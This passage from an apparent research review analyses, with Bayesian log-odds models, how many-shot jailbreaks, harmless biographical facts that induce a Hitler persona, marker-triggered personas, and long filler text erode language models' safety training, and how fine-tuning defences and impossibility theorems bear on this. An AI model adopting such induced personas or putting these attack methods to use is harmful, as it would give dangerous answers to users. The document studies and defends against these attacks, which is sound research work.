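A Bayesian learner should behave this way if it considers narrow hypotheses as well as broad ones. Suppose there are ten topics. Under the broad hypothesis, each harmful request is equally likely to be on any of them, and the assistant answers them all. Under the narrow hypothesis, every request is about deception, and the assistant answers only those. An example about deception has probability 1/10 under the broad hypothesis and 1 under the narrow one. Three such examples therefore favour the narrow hypothesis by 1,000 to 1, and each further one multiplies that ratio by ten. But a single example on another topic rules out the narrow hypothesis.

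So adding examples from one topic can strengthen the evidence for harmful answers on that topic while weakening it on all others. The calculation also predicts that the first example from a second topic will matter far more than the hundredth example from the first topic, which a fairly small experiment could test.

Kim and colleagues dispute the finding. They compared six single-topic sets of examples with a mixed set and found no consistent advantage for variety. At the longest prompts, the single-topic sets succeeded against Llama-3.1-70B between 43% and 100% of the time, and the mixed set 85%. They suggest that their results may differ from those of Anil and colleagues because their examples came largely from public datasets that the models may have seen in training.

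The prompts in that comparison also opened with an instruction to misbehave on any subject. That instruction already states the broad hypothesis, so the model would not have to infer it from the examples, which could reconcile the two studies. But narrow examples sometimes affect answers on other subjects even without such an instruction, as eight pieces of reckless financial or sporting advice did with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

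### Facts that point to a person

The evidence doesn't have to show bad behaviour. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalization*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a series of questions and answers containing biographical facts about Adolf Hitler. Each fact, such as a favourite kind of music or a birthplace near the German border, was harmless on its own, and none named him. They published the results as a blog post in February 2026 and promised a full paper.

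After each set of facts, they asked for personal details, such as the model's name and year of birth, or for its opinions on unrelated matters, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They asked five questions of each type, 20 times each, and another model judged the answers. The share of answers that identified the model as Hitler followed an S-shaped curve and passed 50% at about six facts. The alignment score on the unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100. With 32 facts, it was between 20 and 30.

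Six facts are far fewer than the dozens of demonstrations that Claude 2.0 needed. Suppose the log-odds of this persona start at −12, about 1 in 160,000. Six facts can raise them to zero if each adds 2, a Bayes factor of about 7. The demonstrations of deception given to Claude 2.0 added at most about 0.2 each. Biographical facts can be this informative because few people share all of them. If each of six unrelated facts is true of one person in ten, all six are true of one in a million.

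Copying doesn't explain the result well. The prompt contained no political or ethical opinions to copy, yet the model's answers to political and ethical questions changed. The drop was smaller on a broader set of 38 questions, from about 91 to 74, partly because the persona was unlikely to show in answers to many of them.

Prompt length doesn't explain it either. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used the same method with 15 historical personas and added control prompts. Some contained neutral facts of the same length, and others mixed facts from several personas. The researchers measured the effect with a truth probe, a classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. They compared false statements the person would have believed, such as Darwin's view that light travels through an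 aether, with false statements the person would have rejected.

When the context contained 32 biographical facts about a person, the probe gave higher scores to statements that person would have believed. The gap was about half as large as when a system prompt described the character outright, and control facts did not produce it. The model still represented those statements as false. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that this kind of role-play is shallow.

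That conclusion makes the inferred hypothesis harder to pin down. The facts fit "the writer of these answers is Hitler" and "the user wants an impression of Hitler" equally well. Berczi and colleagues report early signs of both, since the model showed awareness of imitating someone in only some of its answers. The distinction matters for forecasting because a model could play a part in conversation and still refuse to carry out a harmful task in character. It may not matter much to a developer if the harmful answer is the same either way.

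The persona may also affect refusal. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (2025) argues that models act on whatever persona fits the behaviour in their context. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that steering Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona cut its refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the answers were incoherent.

#### One prompt, two personas

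Berczi and colleagues also mixed the biographical facts with an equal number of answers typical of an AI system, such as a statement that it has no birthplace. They put markers around only the biographical examples. When the final question also had markers, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Without them, it stayed closer to the normal assistant. Moving the markers to the ordinary answers reversed the effect.

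The number of facts was the same in both cases, so no formula based on counts can predict the difference. The model had in effect learned a conditional hypothesis, in which the markers determine who is answering. Attention heads that copy from similarly formatted examples could produce the same result, so this experiment is weaker evidence for inference than the change in political answers. Under either explanation, a safety test that omits the markers would miss the behaviour.

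#### When nothing happens

Llama 3.3 70B switched fastest, Qwen3-Next 80B was slower and GPT-OSS 120B was the most resistant. But susceptibility also depended on the persona. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler facts better than Llama, and its alignment fell only to between 70 and 80. The order reversed with examples based on the film *The Terminator*. GPT-4.1 gave the villain's answers about 44% of the time after one example, while Llama gave them only about 30% of the time after 32. Facts about American presidents produced president-related answers 40% to 60% of the time. The prior therefore depends on both the model and the persona, so a single measure of a model's general resistance would have misled a forecaster here.

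Three other sets of examples, about German cities, Israeli dishes and birds, had almost no effect, even with 90 examples in the prompt. The sets came from *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, in which Betley, Cocola and colleagues used such data for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it behave in other contexts as if it were the 19th century, for instance by citing the telegraph as a recent invention.

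Berczi and colleagues think that facts in a prompt can only bring out a persona that the training data represents well. Old bird names don't suggest a particular persona. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing which datasets failed. A narrow hypothesis, "this text uses old names for birds", would also explain the examples completely, so the model would not need to infer anything broader. One way to test the explanation would be to rank new personas by how prominent they are in the training data and check whether the ranking predicts how many facts each one needs.

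### Does length alone weaken refusals?

Meaningless text should have no effect on a model that only weighs evidence. Such text is equally probable whether the assistant is one that complies or one that refuses, so its Bayes factor is 1 and the log-odds should not change. Kim and colleagues' results with filler text are therefore the most direct challenge to this account.

The largest effect was in Llama-3.1-70B. With a prompt of about 500 tokens, it gave harmful answers to about 2% of 50 test requests. Filling the prompt to 128,000 tokens with dummy Latin, which has no content, raised the rate to 95%, an increase of 6.8 in log-odds. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 2% to 42% at 16,000 tokens, then fell to 5% at 128,000. Qwen2.5-72B's rate never rose above about 7%.

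These prompts also opened with the instruction to misbehave, so the padding may only have helped that instruction override the training.

A defender of the evidence account can reply that length lowers the reliability of the trained disposition. Developers may do most of their safety training on short conversations, and a disposition learned there could count for less in a prompt that looks nothing like them. If *w* is the weight of the prior and *c* is the contribution of the instruction, then

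log-odds = w·b + c

With b = −8 and c = 4.2, a weight of 1 gives a rate of 2% and a weight of 0.15 gives 95%. So the reply can reproduce the result for Llama-3.1-70B if the instruction keeps its full strength while the disposition weakens.

That proviso is awkward, because the instruction was at the start of the prompt, so recency should have weakened it too. *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (2025) models forgetting by multiplying the current log-odds by a constant between 0 and 1 before adding each new observation. This shrinks the prior and all earlier evidence alike. If each piece of filler counted as an observation, the log-odds would drift from −3.8 towards zero and the rate towards 50%. The rate could never reach 95%, or rise and then fall as it did in Llama-3.1-8B. The reply works only if one part of the context fades while another persists, on a schedule that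 differs between models, and an explanation that flexible could fit almost any result.

Padding that contains no hostile instruction is a cleaner test. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four 2025 models harmful tasks to carry out as agents with simulated tools. They padded the tasks with up to 200,000 tokens, and in most comparisons the padding was random tokens placed after the task. If length only shrinks the prior, refusal rates should move towards 50%, whether they start above or below it, and stop there.

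GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, which fits. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell, but the paper gives two figures for how far. The results section puts the final rate at around 40%, a little past the stopping point, and the abstract puts it at about 10%, far past it. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high, with no sign of falling. DeepSeek-V3.1's dipped slightly at first, then jumped near the limit of its context window.

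The models were also losing the ability to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless versions fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok's fell to zero at 200,000 tokens. A model that can no longer work out what the task is may fail to refuse it, or may decline it for that reason. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A general loss of ability explains the two opposite trends at least as well as a less reliable disposition does, and it also explains why scores on harmless tasks fell.

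Breakdown could also account for some of Kim and colleagues' findings. With an ordinary, harmless instruction and harmful demonstrations, Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 10% at 256 demonstrations to 92% at 512, where the prompt reached its maximum length. That doubling added 4.6 to the log-odds, much more than it should have under any of the formulas with diminishing returns. Llama-3.1-70B's rate rose similarly, from 4% to 78%, while Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at zero throughout.

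At more moderate lengths, Dai and Patel's data count against a general effect of length. Each harmless example made the prompt longer but made harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on the same Llama model, using prompts with the hostile instruction at the top. Harmless text seems able to make harmful answers either more or less likely, depending on what else the prompt contains.

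The model may also keep its tendency to refuse recognisably harmful requests but fail to detect that a particular request is harmful. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that the internal signal associated with refusing a harmful request weakens as the amount of harmless reasoning text increases. If a few dangerous words make up a tiny share of what the model attends to, the evidence that should trigger a refusal gets weaker.

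An experiment would distinguish these explanations if it added neutral filler to requests of graded severity and measured three things at each length: the log-odds of refusal, performance on harmless tasks, and whether the model can still identify the request as harmful. If the disposition has become less reliable, the log-odds of refusal should fall by the same factor for all requests, and the other two measurements should not change. If the model is losing track of harm, it should get worse at identifying harmful requests as it refuses less. If it is breaking down, its performance on harmless tasks should decline too.

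## What does safety training change in the curve?

Safety training could protect a model against its context in three ways. It could lower the initial log-odds of the unwanted behaviour, so that the context has to raise them further. It could reduce how much each demonstration raises the log-odds. Or it could cap the rate of the behaviour, however much context the model is given.

The table applies each change to the earlier belief-dynamics example, in which the log-odds are −4 plus the square root of the number of demonstrations. The cap in the last column divides every rate by ten.

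| Demonstrations | Before training | Start lowered by 4 | Each demonstration counts half | Capped at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 50% | 1.8% | 12% | 5% |
| 64 | 98% | 50% | 50% | 9.8% |
| 256 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% | 10% |

Either lowering the curve's starting point or halving the weight of each demonstration moves the crossover from 16 demonstrations to 64. A safety test without demonstrations would show a large improvement from the first change and none from the second.

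Such a test can also show an improvement when the crossover hasn't moved. Training often makes a model more confident in general. If it doubled all the log-odds in this example, the rate without demonstrations would fall from 1.8% to 0.03%, but the crossover would stay at 16, because the log-odds there are zero and doubling doesn't change them.

### What a penalty on change predicts

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, called the reference model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability/old probability) over the new model's responses. For a prompt *x*, training then tries to maximise

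average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ reference model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Fan (2026) derives the best solution in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to the probability of each response *y* must be zero, once we require the probabilities to sum to 1:

r(y, x) − β·[ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + 1] − λ = 0

Here r is the reward, π and π_ref are the new and old probabilities, and λ is the same for every response. Solving for π gives

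π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y, x)/β) / Z(x)

Training therefore multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), and Z(x) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose all unsafe answers to a prompt get one reward and all safe answers get another. Dividing the probability of an unsafe answer by that of a safe one removes Z(x), which leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before training − (r_safe − r_unsafe)/β

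With a reward gap of 2 and β = 0.5, training lowers the log-odds of an unsafe answer by 4. If the gap is the same in every context, the shift is too, so training changes *b* but not the effect of each demonstration.

In a more general version of the formula, Fan lets the reward depend on the examples in the prompt. If the reward gap between safe and unsafe answers grew with the number of demonstrations, each demonstration would add less to the log-odds, and a gap that grew in step with the evidence would cancel the evidence's effect completely. So the derivation rules out a change of slope only when the reward is uniform.

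The optimum is also idealised, since practical algorithms only approximate it. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but the derivation doesn't cover ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which lacks the penalty.

A model trained on short conversations has never received a reward in a prompt with 200 demonstrations, so its behaviour there depends on how the training generalises. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of generalisation in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* by fine-tuning two small models on four behaviours, such as flattery and mentioning goblins, under 15 different system prompts. Some behaviours spread to other prompts and some stayed with the prompt used in training. Training generalised less when the training prompt moved the model's activations further from their usual state, with correlations of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

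None of the four behaviours was refusal. But a long record of an assistant misbehaving is also very different from the usual context, so a shift learned in ordinary chat might be weaker there.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the ordinary Qwen3-4B, which refuses harmful requests, with a version fine-tuned to accept them. When the system prompt told the model to accept, the ordinary version accepted 76.1% of requests and the fine-tuned version 100%. When the prompt told it to refuse, they accepted 0% and 26.2%. Training and context both matter, but rates of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so we can't tell from these results whether the two effects add on that scale.

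### The same shift on a log-log graph

A constant shift in log-odds looks different on the graphs that Anil and colleagues used, which plot NLL on logarithmic axes. For a yes-or-no answer,

NLL = ln(1 + e^(−log-odds))

While the answer is unlikely, the NLL is roughly minus the log-odds, so lowering the log-odds by 4 adds about 4 to the NLL. Once the answer is nearly certain, the NLL is roughly e^(−log-odds), so the same change multiplies it by e⁴, or about 55. On a logarithmic axis, multiplying the NLL by a constant moves the curve up without changing its slope.

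| Demonstrations | Log-odds before training | NLL before | NLL after | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 3.05 | 7.00 | 3.95 | 2.3 |
| 4 | −2 | 2.13 | 6.00 | 3.88 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.69 | 4.02 | 3.33 | 5.8 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 38 |
| 256 | 12 | 0.000006 | 0.00034 | 0.00033 | 55 |

Between 1 and 4 demonstrations, the slope on log-log axes falls from 0.26 to 0.11, although each demonstration adds as much to the log-odds as before. Someone who fitted a power law without a floor to this part of the curve would wrongly conclude that training had slowed the model's learning from context.

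### Claude 2.0 during training

Anil and colleagues followed the power law through the training of Claude 2.0 models in 2024. They measured the NLL of insulting answers at several points during supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and of deceptive answers during reinforcement learning. The intercept rose as training went on, which means that unwanted answers became less likely with few demonstrations. The exponent did not fall. (The caption of one graph describes the intercept as decreasing. The main text has it increasing, as it must if the answers become less likely, so the caption probably refers to their probability.)

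They then trained against the attack itself. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote harmless responses to prompts with up to ten harmful demonstrations, and tested the model with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they trained a smaller Claude 2.0 model on attacks of up to ten demonstrations in place of the usual harmlessness prompts. Both methods raised the intercept and left the exponent about the same. Raising the share of attacks to as much as half of the reinforcement learning prompts did not qualitatively change the result, and the floor, K, did not shift significantly either.

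Raising the intercept still gives some protection. If the floor is zero, moving the curve up by one unit on a natural-log axis multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by e^(1/α), which is about 7.4 when α is 0.5. That may be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But a second attack that lowers the intercept by the same amount would undo the gain.

The finding that the exponent didn't change leaves open whether training added a constant to the NLL or multiplied it by a constant, because the graphs would look much the same either way. On the deception task, the NLLs of the long prewritten answers ranged from roughly 500 to 580. Adding 30 to a curve that falls from 540 to 510 reduces its log-log slope by only about 5%, which would be hard to see.

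The higher intercept could also come from greater confidence, because reinforcement learning is known to sharpen a model's probabilities. Anil and colleagues tested this in further experiments and concluded that it wasn't the main reason.

After enough targeted training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made harmless answers more likely, and the slope for those answers approached zero. The model had probably already learned to give such answers without examples, so it had little left to learn from harmless ones, though it still learned something new from harmful ones.

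### Prior, not knowledge

Arora and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by fitting the Bayesian scaling law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and three sets of personality questions. The fitted prior for unsafe behaviour was lower in the tuned model, but enough examples still made the unsafe task almost certain. They concluded that instruction tuning changes the model's prior probability for a task, but not its knowledge of the task.

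Part of that result follows from the Bayesian scaling law itself. Under the law, the probability of the unsafe task always approaches 100% as unsafe examples accumulate, provided they fit that task better than the alternative. The informative findings are that this happened within the context window and that the tuned model's measured probability of unsafe answers also rose.

Arora and colleagues trained small models from scratch on text from five random processes. They then fine-tuned the models on text from just one process and tested whether examples could bring back the other four. With enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior switched abruptly to the process used for fine-tuning. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before this happened. If the same is true of chatbots, a fixed amount of safety training would lower the starting point less in a larger model, but results from models of up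 to 114 million parameters are weak evidence for that.

With DPO, the per-example probabilities changed too, which in the paper's terms means the models' knowledge changed. DPO made text from every process less likely, including the favoured one. This is a known side effect, because DPO rewards only the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. That gap can widen while both responses become less likely.

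All four scaling laws also fitted worse after safety training. Their typical errors on complete curves were about 0.03 after pretraining, 0.07 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.08 after DPO. A formula that fits a base model's curve well may not fit the curve after safety training.

The power law and the Bayesian scaling law both imply that enough context can still override safety training, but they forecast different delays. If safety training raises the power law's intercept and leaves its slope unchanged, it multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by a fixed *factor*. In the Bayesian scaling law, every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence, so if training lowers the prior without changing the model's knowledge, the whole curve shifts later by a fixed *number* of demonstrations.

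Suppose that before safety training, a model has a 50% chance of giving an unwanted answer after 16 demonstrations and a 98% chance after 64. Training then raises the number of demonstrations needed for a 50% chance from 16 to 64. The table shows what each account predicts for the 98% level.

| What training changes | Demonstrations needed for 98% after training |
|---|---|
| Prior, with demonstrations of equal strength | 112 |
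| Prior, with each further demonstration counting for less (δ = 0.5) | 144 |
| Intercept of the power law | 256 |

Measuring two levels before and after training would be enough to tell these apart. Neither research team reports that comparison.

### Resistance without slower learning

A model that seems hard to change through context may still be learning from that context at the normal rate. Berczi and colleagues give an example with the roles reversed, where training instilled a bad disposition and the context supported a good one. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical facts about Hitler, then filled the prompt with ordinary answers from an AI assistant. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time without these answers, and adding them recovered 68% of the lost alignment score. After five epochs, it identified as Hitler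 99% of the time without such answers, and adding them recovered only 14%.

Berczi and colleagues describe the later persona as having crystallised, but the pattern would look much the same if the counter-evidence lowered the persona's log-odds by a constant amount. If we assume that the alignment score recovers in proportion to the fall in the persona's probability, that probability must drop from 71% to about 23% after two epochs of training, and from 99% to about 85% after five. In log-odds, these are falls of 2.1 and 2.9. On this rough conversion, the counter-evidence had at least as much effect on the persona after five epochs as after two, and the extra training had only raised the starting log-odds, from 0.9 to 4.6.

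That fits their own formula, which adds the contributions of fine-tuning and context on the log-odds scale:

log-odds = prior + Δ(fine-tuning) + Δ(context)

Two other results don't fit it as well. In the early epochs, the first four to eight assistant answers made the Hitler persona more likely before further answers made it less likely. The researchers suspect the initial rise occurred because the question-and-answer format resembled the model's fine-tuning data.

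They also trained a version to adopt the persona only when the text contained certain markers. Counter-evidence with the markers cut the persona's rate from 60% to 0%, while counter-evidence without them raised it to 72%. Training had made both the persona and the effect of the evidence depend on the format. A safety disposition could also depend on format, and it would then have no single starting point to measure.

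In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) reports a contrast that looks like clear evidence of slower learning. He gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B twenty business dilemmas, such as whether to halt food production when contamination is rising but still legal. He then added pressure towards the less cautious option, for instance by mentioning a looming bankruptcy. When a model had initially favoured the cautious option, this pressure reversed the base model's preference in 66.7% of cases and the tuned model's in 8.8%.

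The average probabilities, however, suggest that the pressure moved the tuned model slightly more than the base model. In those cases, the base model's probability of choosing caution fell from 0.58 to 0.43, a drop of 0.6 in log-odds, and the tuned model's fell from 0.92 to 0.82, a drop of 0.9. The tuned model rarely changed its preference because it started much further from even chances. This check is crude because it converts averages over dilemmas that differ from one another, and in seven of them the tuned model chose caution in all 50 baseline samples. Still, a low reversal rate alone is poor evidence that training has reduced the effect of context.

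### Training on long attacks

The strongest evidence that training can flatten the curve comes from *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* by Ackerman and Panickssery, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks that contained 8 to 65 demonstrations of insults or harmful answers but ended with an appropriate response. The rest were normal conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples. In half the attacks, they replaced the standard speaker labels with invented ones, as an attacker would have to do if the service stripped out the real labels.

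The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the answers inappropriate in tests of 100 prompts each. The three sets of harmful requests came from different sources, two of which the researchers had not used in training. The longest prompts contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set.

| Test | No demonstrations, before | No demonstrations, after | Longest prompt, before | Longest prompt, after |
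|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 2% | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 5% | 2% | 44% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 1% | 0% | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 1% | 0% | 21% | 4% |

This is close to the opposite of the result for Claude 2.0. The rates without demonstrations hardly changed, and the rise with more demonstrations almost disappeared. The NLL measurements show the same pattern. On the insult task, the slope on log-log axes went from −0.013 to +0.001, so further demonstrations no longer made insults more likely.

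On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was still −0.011 after fine-tuning. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that attacks on that set would begin to succeed again at about 256 demonstrations (roughly 32,000 tokens), well beyond the 8,192 tokens they could test.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from Anil and colleagues' result to the invented speaker labels. They found that without the labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set. The number of demonstrations could also explain the difference. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48. Ackerman and Panickssery's model may have learned to resist attacks of the lengths it had seen, and their test couldn't show whether it would also resist longer ones. They suggest that if it didn't, training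 on longer attacks would help.

Fine-tuning did little damage to harmless learning. The fine-tuned model did as well as before at working out, from up to 64 examples, how to label binary digits as odd or even. However, the training data included similar puzzles, so success on this one task isn't strong evidence that in-context learning survived in general. The model also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In long friendly conversations, both judge models preferred the original model's answers by more than two to one, apparently because fine-tuning had changed the style.

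Another version of the training, which also taught the model to predict the misbehaving assistant's answers inside the attack, flattened the slopes even more. The addition was meant to sharpen the distinction between the fake assistant and the real one. Ackerman and Panickssery didn't pursue this version because of the risk that the model would learn the misbehaviour itself.

### GPT-OSS-20B's flat curve

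At least one released model already has a nearly flat curve. In Dai and Patel's experiments, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 10.3% of harmful requests when given no examples, and its compliance rate stayed close to that with up to 128 examples.

A lower average starting rate doesn't explain this. With 64 examples, Gemma-4-31B's compliance rose 34 to 42 percentage points from 22.4%, a gain of 1.5 to 1.8 in log-odds. The same log-odds gain would have taken GPT-OSS-20B from 10.3% to between 34% and 42%.

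The average may hide a low starting point for most requests, though. Suppose the model always answers a tenth of the test requests, perhaps because they are borderline, and the rest start with log-odds of −12. Demonstrations that added 6 to the log-odds would raise the answer rate on the rest to only 0.25%, so the overall curve would look flat. It would look the same if compliance were capped or if the model ignored demonstrations. Measuring the NLL of unsafe answers could separate these cases, because the NLL would fall steadily if the demonstrations had an effect.

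Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained the model to resist many-shot attacks. Nobody outside the company can check this without a version of the model from before that training. The larger GPT-OSS 120B did adopt personas from biographical facts, so the flat curve doesn't mean that GPT-OSS models don't learn from context at all.

### What training does to the weight of context

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 has public checkpoints, so Dai and Patel could repeat their test of added harmless examples after each stage of its training.

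| Checkpoint | Coefficient of harmless examples (β₂) | Effect of 32 harmless examples on the odds of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | +38% |
| DPO | −0.011 (not significant) | −4% |
| Reinforcement learning (final model) | −0.012 (not significant) | −4% |

After supervised fine-tuning, examples in the prompt of an assistant helping with ordinary requests made the model more likely to help with harmful ones. DPO removed this effect. Reinforcement learning then lowered the overall compliance rate without bringing the effect back.

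A constant shift in log-odds would have left β₂ unchanged, so DPO must have done something else. It may have taught the model to treat helpfulness and compliance with harmful requests as separate. DPO contrasts better and worse responses, which may teach that distinction more clearly than good examples alone. Dai and Patel leave open whether the model's internal representations changed in this way. They also don't report how DPO affected the weight of the *harmful* examples, which matters more for predicting an override.

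Outside safety, there is good evidence that training can make models give more weight to context. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts came from an AI, and others that 80% did. By Bayes' rule, this change should raise the log-odds of answering "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The log-odds shifted by less than that in the base models and by more in most of the post-trained models. In two models with checkpoints for each stage, the larger response emerged during supervised fine-tuning.

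This resembles an integration weight rising from below 1 to above 1. General overconfidence could also produce it, since multiplying all of a model's log-odds by a constant would exaggerate its response to the stated percentage. The difference matters for a safety disposition because a higher weight on context alone would make the crossover occur with less evidence, while general overconfidence would not move it.

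Two other studies from 2026 also find changes in how strongly models respond to their prompts. One of them, *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions, with a wrong answer stated as an opinion in the prompt. Post-training barely changed the components that retrieve the correct answer, but amplified those that carry that opinion.

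*When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) found that the training stage responsible for the changes varies by model. In OLMo 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, preference tuning increased the models' response to a gain stated in the prompt. In OLMo 3 Think, which has the same base model as OLMo 3 Instruct, the changes came with supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning added nothing. A forecaster therefore can't assume that the same training stage affects the curve in the same way in every model.

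Developers want an assistant to take its instructions and its users' statements seriously, but these findings make it plausible that training for this also increases the influence of hostile context. Safety training would then have to lower the curve's starting point far enough to compensate, or teach the model which parts of its context to discount.

### Training for consistency

Some recent work targets discounting directly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) starts from the observation that disguising a harmful request doesn't change its intent. The researchers paired 100 harmful requests with versions rewritten as role-play, hypothetical scenarios and similar framings. They trained the model to respond to each disguised version as it already responded to the plain request, and tested it on another 100 requests.

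In terms of cue combination, this training is meant to set the weight of the framing to zero. The prediction of a constant shift doesn't apply to it, because the correction needed depends on the context. For example, the training must lower the log-odds of complying by 2 when a disguise adds 2, and by 5 when a disguise adds 5.

The disguises in that study were rewritten single requests, so the results don't show what happens to the slope when a prompt contains hundreds of demonstrations. Chen and colleagues proposed a defence against many-shot attacks in the same year, but it adds one safe demonstration when the model is in use and does not change the trained weights.

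No published study appears to have measured the many-shot slope of a 2026 model before and after training meant to flatten it. An informative study would train the model on attacks with up to about 50 demonstrations, test it with 500, and measure both the probabilities of short answers and the rate of unsafe answers. It would also need to test several harmless tasks that the model can learn only from its prompt, because the training could flatten the harmful curve by making the model learn less from all kinds of examples.

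## How robust can safety training be against context?

Safety training can make a behaviour less likely without ruling it out, so enough context might still bring it back. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will always bring back a behaviour that still has any chance of occurring, however small. How much this matters in practice depends on whether real models meet those assumptions and how long the prompt has to be.

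### The impossibility argument

Wolf and colleagues write a model's probability for any text as a weighted average of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

P(text) = ρ·P_bad(text) + (1 − ρ)·P_good(text)

The weight ρ (printed as α in the paper) is the prior probability of the bad component. They assume that every sentence has a true score for the behaviour, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. The theorem also needs three conditions:

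- The weight ρ is above zero.
- The bad component has a negative average score after every possible prompt, so no context can make it behave well.
- Text written by the bad component stays recognisable. Each further sentence of it adds at least Δ, on average, to ln(P_bad/P_good), however long the text already is.

After a prompt, the log-odds of the bad component are ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) plus ln(P_bad/P_good) for that prompt. This is the usual sum of a prior and the evidence. Text from the bad component adds at least Δ per sentence on average, and some prompt must do at least as well as the average, so a prompt exists that makes the bad component dominate. To bring the model's average score within ε of the level guaranteed for the bad component, it is enough to use

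(1/Δ)·(ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) sentences

If each sentence is worth 2, making the bad component a million times rarer lengthens this prompt by only seven sentences.

Common defences also lengthen the prompt needed to override safety training, but they don't make the model safe. A protective system prompt adds a number of sentences proportional to its length. In a conversation, the user has to outweigh the model's well-behaved replies. If the developer generates *n* answers and shows only the safest, the required prompt grows by ln(*n*)/Δ sentences, so picking from 100 answers gives the same protection as making ρ a hundred times smaller.

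The experiments in which language models failed tests of Bayesian learning don't refute this argument. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so conditioning on a prompt follows Bayes' rule automatically. But the argument also assumes that the model's distribution splits into two components with the required properties, and that assumption can fail.

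Wolf and colleagues describe the result as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem also requires the model to contain something like a consistently harmful persona. A model that answers one harmful request in 1,000, at random and regardless of context, has no such persona. It gives ten harmful answers in a row with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, so a component that always answers harmfully can't have a weight above that, and longer runs lower the limit to zero. No prompt would raise this model's rate of harmful answers. Only experiments can show whether a given model contains such a persona.

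Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the chat version of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. They couldn't extract the model's bad component, so they used a copy fine-tuned to behave badly in its place. Text from the copy shifted the original model towards the bad behaviour within about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate, and a protective system prompt delayed the shift by about one sentence. The behaviours were a lack of agreeableness and anti-immigration views, so the experiment didn't test whether the model would answer dangerous requests.

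The same method gave an estimate of about five times as much evidence per sentence in the chat model as in the base model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. If training lowered the starting log-odds from −6 to −30 and made each sentence five times as informative, the crossover would still come after the same number of sentences.

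### A bound on the number of shots

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to demonstrations. The paper assumes that each request is equally probable under the harmful and safe components, that neither component's probabilities depend on earlier conversation, and that every demonstrated answer is more than e^Δ times as probable under the component it illustrates as under the other.

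After *k* harmful demonstrations, the safe component's probability for the prompt is then at most e^(−kΔ) times the harmful component's. Wei and colleagues show that the model's expected harmfulness falls short of the harmful component's by at most (2/ρ)·e^(−kΔ). Setting this equal to ε and solving for *k* gives the number of demonstrations that is enough:

k = (1/Δ)·(ln 2 + ln(1/ρ) + ln(1/ε))

For demonstrations of refusal, 1 − ρ replaces ρ in the formula. With ρ = 0.001, Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, it gives about 10 harmful demonstrations but only 3 refusals, because the model already leans towards refusing.

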